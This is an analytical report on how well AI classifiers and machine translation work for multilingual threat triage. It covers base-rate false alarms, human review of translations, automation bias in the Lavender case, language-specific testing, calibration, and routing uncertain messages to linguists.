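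Even with a very low false-positive rate, most flags can be false if the targets are rare enough. Leaked slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), *skynet courier detection via machine learning*, describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The software analysed how people travelled and used their phones, not what they said. At a threshold that missed half of the known couriers, it flagged 0.18% of 100,000 random phones, and extra training examples reduced this to 0.008%. At the lower rate, it would flag about 4,400 of the 55 million phones by mistake. If, hypothetically, 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, about 1% of the flags would be right. The NSA had seven known couriers' phones to test on, too few to estimate the miss rate reliably.

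### How large a test would have to be

If a system flags none of the harmless messages in a test, that result limits how high its false alarm rate is likely to be, though it can't prove the rate is zero. If the true false alarm rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent harmless messages all go unflagged is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For more than about 30 cases, the limit is close to 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three.

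An evaluator needs about 50,000 harmless messages without a false flag to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than 0.006%. A single false flag would raise the requirement to about 79,000. The system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.006% would average three false flags in 50,000 harmless messages and pass only 5% of the time. A system would need a true rate of about one false flag in 220,000 to pass four times in five.

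Public test sets are far smaller. Sabadin and colleagues had between 882 and 973 harmless sentences per language and ran the guard models on as few as 418 of them. Even if a system had flagged none of the 973 English sentences, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be about 0.3%. With that false-alarm rate and a 40% miss rate, fewer than 2% of the flags in the million-message example would be correct. The real limit would be higher, because the rule of three assumes independent cases and many of the sentences come from the same templates.

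These test sets were large enough to compare languages, which was their purpose. The researchers calculated that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 independent cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

An agency could run the larger test more easily than outside researchers, because it already has the messages. Nearly all randomly chosen messages are harmless, so a speaker of the language would have to read only those the system flagged. The NSA took a similar shortcut when it assumed random phones did not belong to couriers. The agency would still need 50,000 messages in each language or dialect.

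Measuring the miss rate is harder. Estimating a miss rate of around 40% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 confirmed threats, nearly as many as the entire hypothetical set of one million contains. Someone would have to find those threats without relying on the system under test.

### When low precision is acceptable

Agencies can reply that triage only decides what people read first. The Department of Justice's list of AI uses describes an FBI system that scores tips so that the most urgent are "first in the queue for human review". According to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel wrote in May 2026 that every tip now receives a "lead value" of this kind. He credits AI triage with helping to stop a school shooting in North Carolina.

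A ranking can be useful even if most of the items at the top are harmless. When the NSA ranked its 55 million phones, the top 100 included six that it had already chosen for surveillance, compared with an average of 0.13 in a random 100. Six in 100 would be a terrible basis for arrests, but it is a much better place to start looking than a random list. (The agency's earlier choice of those six doesn't prove that they belonged to couriers.)

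Whether a flag is worth checking depends on the system's precision, the harm that catching a threat would prevent, the cost of the check, and the harm a false flag does to the sender. Suppose a speaker of the language takes 10 minutes to check a flag, at a cost of $20. With these invented figures, finding one threat costs about $2,200 with the stronger system and $16,700 with the weaker one. Most governments would pay either sum to prevent an attack.

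The shortage of linguists is probably a bigger constraint than money. Checking all of the weaker system's flags would take about 8,300 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than five linguists. An agency with one Tigrinya speaker couldn't do it. Patel argues that because AI translates with 80% accuracy, linguists can concentrate on the other 20%, but they would first have to know which translations are wrong.

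The base rate of threats is much higher in tips than in mass monitoring, because the people who send tips have already done a first round of sorting. The Department of Justice reports in its 2027 budget request that the FBI's tip centre received over two million calls and electronic tips in the 2025 fiscal year, including more than 6,800 about threats to life. Threats to life therefore made up about 0.34% of the total, which is 34 times the base rate in the million-message example. The table applies the same invented error rates to both.

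| Source of messages | Base rate | Precision, stronger system | Precision, weaker system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass monitoring (invented) | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.12% |
| FBI tips | 0.34% | 23% | 4% |

The FBI's count is only a rough guide to the base rate, because some reported threats to life will have been unfounded and some of the other tips concerned serious crimes. But a team could reasonably work through a queue in which one flag in four, or even one in 25, deserves urgent attention.

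The defence weakens if a flag has consequences before anyone has checked it. A false flag does little harm if a linguist reads one message and closes the file, although someone has still read a private message. If officers question everyone the weaker system flags, they will question 833 harmless people for each real threat. If we value the harm of questioning each harmless person at an invented $1,000, the cost of finding one threat rises from about $17,000 to $850,000. The National Research Council's committee also counted harms to security, such as losing valuable employees after false accusations and relaxing other precautions because of too much faith in the test.

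A low rank is harmless only if somebody eventually reads the message. In the weaker system's results, 40 of the 100 threats are among the roughly 950,000 unflagged messages, so an analyst would have to read about 24,000 of these for each threat found. FBI officials have said that a person assesses every tip. If so, a low score delays the discovery of a threat but doesn't prevent it. But FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes a 2023 inventory entry under which social media posts sent to the FBI reach the tip system only if they score above a threshold, so posts below it are excluded without human review. FedScoop also obtained a 2019 email in which an FBI technology specialist warned colleagues about two tips, from a very small sample, that "would have been closed in the new workflow".

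The European Union's highest court accepted a version of the ranking defence in June 2022, when it upheld a directive on screening airline passengers' data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), the court acknowledged that the automated analysis wrongly identified five out of six of the people it flagged. The court held that the system's suitability depends mainly on people verifying the results properly. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object that the judges never addressed the base rate problem or decided how many false flags would be too many. They also doubt that officials can meaningfully review thousands of false matches.

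## Studies of people checking machine translations and flags

Agencies usually answer worries about false flags by saying that a person reviews each flag. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer can read. A source-language checker reads the original message, while an English-only reader sees just the machine's translation or summary, like an ICE analyst who dismisses a tip without opening the details. Other reviewers don't know the language but have aids such as back-translation, in which a machine turns its translation back into the original language, or a quality score, a program's estimate of how good a translation is.

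### The same flags, checked two ways

In the invented example of a million messages, the weaker system flagged 60 real threats and 49,995 harmless messages. Suppose two reviewers each check all of these flags, one who reads the source language and one who reads only English. Each keeps 90% of the true flags, but the source-language reader keeps 5% of the false ones while the English-only reader keeps half.

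| | True flags | False flags | Precision | False flags for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 60 | 49,995 | 0.12% | 833 |
| After the English-only reader | 54 | 24,998 | 0.2% | 463 |
| After the source-language checker | 54 | 2,500 | 2.1% | 46 |

Both reviewers wrongly dismiss six real threats. The odds that a flag is right rise 18-fold (90% ÷ 5%) when the source-language checker confirms it, but only 1.8-fold when the English-only reader does. Even after the source-language check, the remaining flags include 46 harmless messages for every threat, which might justify a closer look but not an arrest.

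The source-language checker does better because the original message doesn't contain the translation errors that can cause false flags. Suppose half of the false flags come from mistranslations, such as the wedding that became an attack on guards, and half come from the classifier wrongly flagging accurate translations, such as a tip that quotes a neighbour's threat. An English-only reader can see that the tip is quoting the threat and dismiss the flag. But the wedding note still looks like a threat to this reader, who has only the mistranslation that the classifier was given.

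A second English-only reader wouldn't help much, because the same mistranslations would mislead both readers. About 25,000 false flags would remain, compared with about 12,500 if the readers made independent mistakes.

### What people notice when they read only English

The museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which people who knew no Spanish noticed none of the errors, used translations that came partly from language models. To test whether the errors affected decisions, visitors were asked to choose which of two photos matched each Spanish message. One message said that the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs". When a mistranslation pointed to the wrong photo, visitors with little or no Spanish chose wrongly more often, but were about as confident as they were with a correct translation. The mistranslations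 did not make visitors with strong Spanish less accurate.

Martindale and Carpuat (2025) ran a study much closer to real triage in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*. They tested 26 analysts from a US intelligence agency who were experienced in sorting machine-translated text and knew little or no Persian. The analysts read machine translations of comments from Persian news sites about the war in Ukraine and about Hezbollah and Islamic State. They marked each comment as relevant or "nothing to report", then noted whom it was about and whether the writer approved of them. Two Persian-language analysts had already labelled the originals.

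Twelve of the analysts worked mainly from a single modern translation. With that translation alone, they correctly identified a comment's subject nearly 80% of the time and the writer's attitude 70.5% of the time. Their accuracy on attitude was 67.7% when the translation was bad and only 72.5% when it was good. The comments were short, informal and hard to follow out of context, which may explain the errors that remained with good translations. Attitude matters more than subject in a search for threats, since both supporters and opponents of Hezbollah will mention it.

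The other 14 analysts saw a second translation beside the first. Martindale and Carpuat chose two systems with different training data so that they would be unlikely to invent the same content, which made the second translation partly independent evidence. They estimated that seeing it would raise an analyst's chance of judging relevance correctly from 75% to about 87%. Adding the output of an old dictionary-based program instead would raise it from 75% to about 82%. Its English was clumsy, but every word came from a particular Persian word, and several analysts used it to look for keywords.

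Neither addition reliably improved judgements of attitude, although a study of 26 people could easily miss a moderate gain. Martindale and Carpuat therefore advise agencies to continue having someone who knows the language verify a machine translation before reporting from it.

These results may not match an analyst's performance today. The translation systems predate large language models, and the researchers deliberately included comments with misleading translations. Just over half of the comments were relevant, so the analysts were not searching for rare messages.

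A bad translation does the most damage when people believe it. *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, 2021) found that believability is closely related to fluency but distinct from it. *When Good MT Goes Bad* reports that fluency explains most judgements of believability and that plausibility also contributes.

### Language exams on machine-translated Arabic

Twenty years ago, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US military, tested whether English speakers could pass an Arabic exam using machine translation. They adapted the Defense Language Proficiency Test, which the military uses to decide whether someone can work as a linguist. Participants read English translations of Arabic texts and answered questions about them. To pass a level, they had to score 70% on that level and on every level below it. Level 2 covers concrete facts, while Level 3 covers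 opinions, hypotheses and things a writer implies.

Jones, Gibson and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Human Readability of Machine Generated Text*, found that English speakers could reach Level 2 with machine-translated text, but not Level 3. They then had people from four Arab countries read 22 of the Level 2 texts aloud, and ran the recordings through speech recognition and then machine translation. The recogniser got about 27% of the words wrong, and the 32 people who read the resulting translations failed Level 2.

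*ILR-Based MT Comprehension Test with Multi-Level Questions* (Jones, Herzog and colleagues, 2007) reports the share of questions that 49 people answered correctly on a new version of a comprehension test in August 2006. The test had 228 questions on 24 documents. Each person read some documents in a professional translation and others in a machine translation.

| Questions | Professional translation | Machine translation |
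|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 74% |
| Level 1 and below | 97% | 77% |
| Level 2 | 96% | 82% |
| Level 2+ | 91% | 76% |
| Level 3 | 88% | 51% |

Most of the Level 3 documents came from talk radio, so some of the drop at that level may be due to speech recognition rather than difficult ideas.

Readers of machine translations correctly answered 71% of questions about people's names, compared with 83% of other questions. An error in a name can direct suspicion at the wrong person. The overall quality of a translation does not reliably predict whether readers will get a fact they need. One news broadcast was translated fairly accurately, but the translation dropped the name that a question asked for, so none of its readers could answer. Everyone correctly answered a question about a text on foot massage even though its translation was badly garbled.

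Current systems translate Arabic far better, so the 74% figure is out of date. But GPT-4.1's scores in African languages showed that the gap between facts and implied meaning remains.

### Back-translation, quality scores and other aids

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four aids on 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Participants read COVID-19 advice in English with a Spanish translation and decided whether the translation was safe to give to a neighbour. They judged 20 examples, half of them safe, first without an aid and then with one.

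| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Right decisions changed to wrong ones (share of all decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The table listed factual questions about the advice, with one set of answers from the English original and another from the back-translation. A mismatch showed where the meaning might have changed. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved decisions. With the best aid, people were still wrong nearly a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

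The best aid for physicians depended on the kind of translation error. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. Thirty then got a quality label based on a program's score, and 35 got a back-translation.

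Quality labels improved decisions overall, raising the average score from 11.2 to 19.6 on a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. With back-translation, the average rose only from 7.9 to 8.6, but physicians were much better able to spot dangerous errors. The table shows the share of physicians who made the right decision on three risky translations.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk to the patient | With back-translation | With quality label |
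|---|---|---|---|
| Draining fluid from a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Antibiotic doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The quality program missed many of the risky translations. Bilingual physicians judged nine of the 28 translations to pose a moderate or greater risk, but the program gave only two of these nine its lowest label and labelled another two as fully consistent with the original. A wrongly high score is worse than no score, because it gives the reader a reason to stop worrying. Physicians who used back-translation did worse at recognising good translations.

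An intelligence analyst can't use back-translation the way people in both experiments did, because they could read the original and needed help with the translation. An analyst who can't read Arabic can read only the translation of an Arabic message, so translating it back into Arabic doesn't help. Ki and colleagues note that back-translation would not suit such readers and that the question table would need a new design. Quality scores would still work, as would a second translation from a different system. The doctors' success at catching dangerous errors may not carry over to analysts.

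### Messages that no reviewer sees

In IARPA's MATERIAL programme, people who read only English judged search results from short English summaries. They never saw the documents the search had left out.

Late in the programme, NIST raised the penalty for false alarms after human review from 40 to 600 in two of the languages. A false alarm rate of 0.1% then lowered a system's score by 0.6 points out of 1, up from 0.04. NIST wanted to push the teams to write summaries that helped judges reject wrong results and keep right ones.

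Galušcáková, Oard and colleagues (2020), in *MATERIALizing Cross-Language Information Retrieval*, analysed a test from October 2019 in which three teams ran 1,000 English queries on Lithuanian text and speech. Only 11% to 31% of the results were relevant, depending on the team and the type of document, so the judges would have had to reject most of them. Recorded conversations had the lowest share of relevant results and the widest spread between teams, from 11% to 28%.

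All three teams also missed the same 1,258 of 12,959 correct matches between a query and a text, or about 10%. Some misses had simple causes. For example, a search for "faucet" failed to find a document that the software had translated with "tap". Although the teams used different translation and search methods, running all three systems side by side would not have recovered these matches.

Search scores were higher in the programme's final phase. Agarwal and colleagues report best scores of 0.83 to 0.85 for text in Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian, and 0.72 to 0.80 for speech, before any human review. The best earlier scores for Lithuanian were 0.65 for text and 0.61 for speech, but the comparison is loose because the languages differ. The score subtracts the miss rate from 1, so a score of 0.85 means that the search missed at most 15% of the relevant documents on average.

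Reviewing flags cannot reduce the number of missed threats and may increase it. In the invented example, the software fails to flag 40 threats, and either reviewer discards six more.

### Automation bias and the review of Lavender's targets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. The experiment by Ki and colleagues shows a mild form of it. People who read a language model's explanation changed a right decision to a wrong one nearly twice as often as those who saw a back-translation, though participants rated the two aids equally helpful. The explanation included a judgment of whether the translation was good, while people who saw the back-translation had to judge that themselves by comparing two English texts.

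The opposite mistake was more common. People stuck with a wrong decision after seeing the aid in 15% to 26% of cases, depending on the type of aid. Automation bias may therefore matter less than a reviewer's first impression, and in triage the flag creates that impression before the reviewer has read anything.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that visitors who didn't know Spanish often followed a bad translation because they had no other way to decide, not because they trusted it. If analysts are in the same position, warning them about machine errors won't help much unless they also have someone to ask.

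The best-known field evidence comes from Lavender, the Israeli army's targeting programme. According to +972 Magazine's investigation, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the Gaza war without examining the intelligence behind them. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

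A check like this can remove only one kind of error. If the system mistook a male teacher for a militant, the check would miss the mistake, because the reviewer looks at the case without gathering evidence about whether the man is a militant.

The army disputes this account. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. Both accounts could be true, since the army is describing its requirements and the sources are describing what some officers did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds the accounts partly compatible. It identifies the central issue as what happens after the machine's initial screening, and whether anyone vets the targets before they go to the strike team.

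Even if the sources are right, automation bias may not be the main cause. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. An officer who distrusted the machine but had only 20 seconds would probably approve most targets too. The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

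Lavender scored people rather than translating messages, so the case is evidence about hurried review, not language. A reviewer who can't read the original messages would have even less information to judge from.

### Checkers who read the original

People who check a translation against the original need to know the original language well. In the museum experiment, the 36 visitors with strong Spanish noticed every kind of error, while the 353 who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. An officer who has taken a course in Arabic might therefore feel able to check a message but miss an error in its meaning. The visitors rated their own Spanish, and agencies should probably not rely on self-ratings when they choose checkers.

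Fluent speakers also make mistakes and disagree. When Ki and colleagues prepared their test, five bilingual people judged whether each Spanish translation was safe to share. Their agreement was only moderate (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the texts were plain health advice in a well-supported language. The three bilingual physicians who rated the Chinese translations for Mehandru and colleagues had to meet to resolve their disagreements. Agreement could easily be worse for slang in a dialect with no standard spelling.

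A checker who starts from the machine's translation can also fail to provide independent evidence, as may have happened with the Israeli reviewer in the "payment" case.

Small differences in a checker's accuracy greatly affect precision when most flags are false. If the source-language checker in the invented example kept 10% of the false flags instead of 5%, about 5,000 of them would remain, and precision would fall from 2.1% to 1.1%.

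Agencies rarely have enough qualified linguists to check everything, and the FBI's backlog of unheard recordings was one result. According to Martindale and Carpuat, intelligence agencies collect too much text for people who know the language to sort it. Analysts who don't know the language therefore use machine translation to choose what to send to human translators.

The invented example shows why this arrangement can make sense even though English-only readers barely improve precision. Suppose an agency has one linguist for the language, who can check 9,600 flags a year (six an hour for 1,600 hours). If the linguist takes flags at random from all 50,055, about 12 of them will be real threats, and the linguist will recognise about 10. If English-only readers first cut the flags to about 25,000, the linguist will reach about 21 real threats and recognise about 19. This nearly doubles the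 number of threats the linguist finds, but the readers discard six others, and another 33 are still unchecked at the end of the year.

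## Trials of testing and routing rules that could reduce false alarms

A linguist who can check 9,600 flags a year will find more threats if fewer of those flags are false. An agency can reduce false flags by testing the software in each language before using it and by limiting what the software may decide alone. Researchers tried many such practices in 2025 and 2026, but on hate speech, news topics and voice assistant commands rather than on threats.

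### Test messages from native speakers

Sabadin and colleagues propose a test protocol alongside their results for eleven languages. Native speakers write or check the test messages, and each harmful message has a harmless partner that shares as many of its words as possible. Some harmful messages contain no alarming words. The test also covers dialects, mixed languages and informal scripts where people use them. The evaluator reports the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the AUC for each language or dialect, and compares the AUC with native speakers' accuracy on the same messages.

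One pair of test messages shows the limits of testing single messages. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming if a strange adult sends it to a 13-year-old and harmless if an older sibling is planning a surprise present. Because the words are identical, a fair test has to include the information the system will have about the sender and the conversation.

Reporting both error rates shows whether reducing false alarms has increased misses. Sabadin and colleagues advise that an agency that raises the threshold to reduce false alarms in Arabic should treat the fix as unfinished until someone has measured its effect on misses.

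Translating English test messages with a language model is cheaper than hiring writers, but it makes a system look better than it is. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each option in a fixed list. In all 23 comparisons, the models answered the same questions more accurately when a language model had translated them than when a human had. On a Tamil reading test, the models scored 15.3 points below their English score with the human translation and 6.2 points below it with the machine translation. Machine translations probably stay closer to the English wording, which these models handle better.

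Mustafa and Wu found that most multilingual safety benchmarks rely at least partly on translated English. According to the paper on one benchmark, ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers, so a translated test may lack the messages that matter most for triage. Of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 18 made no allowance for dialects or mixed languages, and only five systematically measured false alarms. One of those five tested filters that block statistically unusual text. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones.

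A test written by native speakers isn't necessarily a good one. About two-thirds of the people who wrote one Arabic benchmark came from Egypt, so it would be a weak test for Palestinian Arabic. Using native writers also costs more. One 28-language project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its text. If each message took ten minutes (an invented figure), 400 messages in one language would cost up to $3,600. An agency could easily afford that for one language, but the total would grow over dozens of dialects.

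### How large a gap between languages means something

Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and an evaluator tests it on 100 messages per language. Chance typically moves each measured rate by about 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), and the highest and lowest of the ten rates will differ by about three times that on average. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this case 20,000 times and found an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst languages, even though the true rates were identical. The expected gap falls to 4.6 points with 400 messages per language and rises to 11.1 points with 20 languages and 100 messages each.

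A ranking of languages will always put one last, even if the true gap between them is zero. Bootstrap intervals, a common way to express uncertainty by resampling the test results many times, work badly for the gap between the best and worst languages because that gap can't be negative. In the simulations, the interval never included zero when the true gap was zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

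Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages thousands of times while keeping the number of messages in each language the same. The average gap after shuffling is the gap that chance alone would produce. These are the results for the two larger guard models in the hate speech test.

| Model and error | Observed gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
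| Larger Qwen3Guard, missed hate | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| Larger Qwen3Guard, false alarms | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| PolyGuard, missed hate | 39.3 | 12.7 |
| PolyGuard, false alarms | 12.3 | 12.6 |

Both models clearly missed more hate speech in some languages than in others, but the differences in false alarms could all be due to chance. Chance alone could produce large gaps, partly because the test sentences came from so few templates.

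As noted earlier, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 200 independent messages per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These figures apply to each type of error separately, so an evaluator needs at least 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages in every language or dialect. A test of this size can show that a system treats Somali speakers worse than others, but proving that false alarms are rare enough for mass monitoring takes around 50,000 harmless messages.

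### Language models as graders

An agency with few speakers of a language may want one language model to grade another's work. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models correct answers to the same questions in 25 languages and asked whether each answer was right. The agreement between a model's verdicts across languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was especially low in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably raised it.

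The 0.3 figure overstates the disagreement, because the statistic corrects for chance and drops sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers, yet its agreement score was 0.14. A more serious weakness is that all the answers were correct, so the experiment can't show whether a judge would notice a wrong answer in Telugu. The models are also dated.

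Later studies had similar results. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that most of the six judges it tested gave consistent safety verdicts on violence across English and five translated versions, but consistency was often much lower for another category of harm. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on original answers with its verdicts on their English translations. The two sets of verdicts were close for well-resourced languages but differed somewhat for Zulu.

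Fu and Liu found that combining several LLM judges improved consistency. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource grading, and only one combined the verdicts of different judges. Several judges can still misread a text in the same way, so a speaker of each language should check a sample of the verdicts in that language before an agency relies on them.

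### Confidence and separate thresholds

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in over 100 languages. For the open model LLaMA3, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 4.6 percentage points in English and 23.1 points in other languages.

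Training a model to follow instructions may be one cause of overconfidence in low-resource languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that such training in well-resourced languages made models more confident in low-resource ones, with little or no gain in accuracy.

Overconfidence makes a confidence threshold set in English unsafe in other languages. In tests by Du and colleagues, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8 points. The researchers set a threshold at which 95% of a model's accepted answers in English were right. At the same threshold in Tamil, only 90% were right, so the error rate doubled.

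Results also differed between tasks, which the average does not show. Models were as good at naming a text's topic in other languages as in English, but on human-translated text their accuracy at recognising toxicity fell by 20 points in Thai and 37 in Swahili. An agency should therefore set its threshold based on the task it will use the system for.

Resetting the threshold for each language took fairly few labelled examples. Accuracy on new items reached 93.7% with 50 examples per language and 94.7% with 200. However, the models could then accept fewer answers (60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English), and someone has to handle the rest.

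Another remedy is to correct the models' confidence scores. Du and colleagues used 500 labelled examples per language to rescale each model's probabilities, which cut the average calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9% without changing any answers. Zhou and colleagues got better confidence estimates from a model's late middle layers than from its final one. This method needs no extra training, but it requires access to the model's internal layers, which buyers of commercial models usually lack. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, improved calibration in the study of instruction training but slightly worsened overconfidence outside English in the tests by Du and colleagues.

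These experiments aimed for a set share of correct answers, which is a poor target when threats are rare, because a system that calls everything harmless is nearly always right. Triage needs a threshold that limits the false alarm rate, and an agency can set one using harmless messages alone. *Omnilingual MT* did this for toxic translations, choosing a threshold for each language pair that would flag about 5% of harmless sentences. An agency could score 10,000 random Somali messages and pick the threshold that only ten of them exceed, giving a false alarm rate of roughly 0.1%. It would still need harmful messages to measure how many threats that threshold misses.

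### Why a threshold can't rescue a system with an AUC near 0.5

Flagging messages that score above a threshold helps only if threats tend to score higher than harmless messages. When a system gives both kinds of message the same distribution of scores, its AUC is 0.5 and every threshold flags the same share of each. A low threshold might flag 20% of each kind, and a high one 1%. In both cases, a flagged message is no more likely to be a threat than one picked at random.

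The larger Qwen3Guard performed close to chance in romanised Hindi, with an AUC of 0.54. It flagged 22.9% of hateful sentences and 19.9% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a threat by only 1.15. If 100 messages in a million were threats, precision would be 0.0115%, compared with a base rate of 0.01%.

Setting a separate threshold for each language can make a weak classifier look fair. The toxicity classifier barely distinguished hateful sentences from harmless ones in either French (AUC 0.53) or Portuguese (AUC 0.62). Separate thresholds would even out its very different false alarm rates in the two languages, but they would not make it any better at telling the sentences apart.

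A system with an AUC near 0.5 can still have a useful threshold. It might rank a few threats at the very top and the others near the bottom, so an evaluator should look at the highest scores before rejecting it. Sabadin and colleagues also used deliberately difficult sentences, and the AUC would be higher on ordinary messages.

Choosing a different model may help more than adjusting a weak one. In the tests by Du and colleagues, eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. One developer's Qwen3.8-based model lost 15 points in Tamil, while the same developer's Gemma 4-based model lost 3. Rankings on an English leaderboard only moderately predicted accuracy across the 14 languages.

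Extra training in the language also helps, but only partly. After Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 on 24,000 English items, it scored 19.6 points lower in Tamil than in English. Replacing 2,000 of those items with Tamil ones reduced the gap to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. No mix of training data reduced it to 4 points, which was Gemma 4's gap without any such training.

### Sending uncertain messages to a person

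A system can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the message to a linguist. This can reduce both false alarms and misses, provided that the agency treats "uncertain" messages as needing review rather than as harmless.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tested abstention, in which a system sends items it is unsure about to a person, on news articles and tweets in African languages. With one threshold for all languages, the system sent 9.5% of Somali articles to a person, and 79.5% of the topic labels it assigned to the rest were right. With a threshold set for Somali, 94.4% were right, but the system sent 42.9% of the articles to a person. At that rate, an agency with 100,000 Somali messages a year would have to review about 43,000 of them, more than four years' work for one linguist. The system was a simple classifier that runs on an ordinary computer,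 and a better one would abstain less.

The same study gives the best evidence for sending some languages straight to a linguist. The system was not trained on Oromo, yet under the shared threshold it classified 9.3% of Oromo tweets as positive, negative or neutral without help. It was right 33.8% of the time, about the same as guessing among three options. A threshold set for Oromo sent 96.8% of the tweets to a person, so the software saved almost no work.

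PolyGuard's results in Arabic and romanised Hindi showed that an agency can't rely on a vendor's list of supported languages to decide which ones to route this way. If the agency can't find a tester for a language, it could use the round-trip translation test by Skorobogat and colleagues as a rough screen. They say that translations scoring below the pass mark of 80 should go to a human reviewer. The test may exclude some languages that the model reads better than it writes.

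Routing also depends on language identification, which is unreliable in low-resource languages. If the software labeled an Oromo message as Somali, the message would get the wrong threshold and go to the wrong linguist.

A shared threshold can also make a system abstain too often in some languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial services on voice-assistant commands in 51 languages, accepting an answer only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English commands without human review, but only 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. The error rate among accepted answers was at most 8.2% in any language. In triage, such a system would not make many more errors about Swahili speakers than about English speakers, but people would read more of the Swahili speakers' private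 messages.

Translating the commands into English first nearly closed this gap. The share of Swahili commands that gpt-6-luna handled rose from 36% to 58%, though errors among the accepted answers also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%. The commands were unusually easy to translate because they were themselves translations from English, and 18.4% of the new translations matched the original English.

Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough to set a threshold, while Yao and colleagues found that 300 were often too few. The two teams set different standards. Vangala and Vangala aimed to meet their target on average and accepted that one sample might miss it by 2 or 3 points. Yao and colleagues wanted 90% confidence that no more than 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. Meeting that standard requires at least 45 accepted answers, even if all of them are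 correct, because a system with a 5% error rate has about a 10% chance of getting 45 in a row right. With 300 examples per language, Yao and colleagues could certify a threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's service and 55% for Perplexity's. For OpenAI's, they could do so in only 18% of trials, even with 500 examples.

Abstention works only if a model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had small models pass their least confident answers to larger ones in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. On topic classification, low confidence predicted fairly well which answers the larger model would correct. It was a weaker predictor on reading comprehension, and no better than chance on difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. Even among the small models' most confident fifth of answers, 63% to 86% were wrong.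 These models were tiny by late 2026 standards, but deciding what a sender means may be more like reasoning than like classifying a topic.

Ranking answers from all languages together by confidence also divided the help unevenly. In one case, the share of answers passed on differed by 30 percentage points between languages. Hossen and colleagues fixed this by passing on the same share of answers from each language, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. An agency could similarly reserve part of its linguists' time for each language, although equal shares make less sense when the software is much worse in one language than in another.

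### Checks after the system is in use

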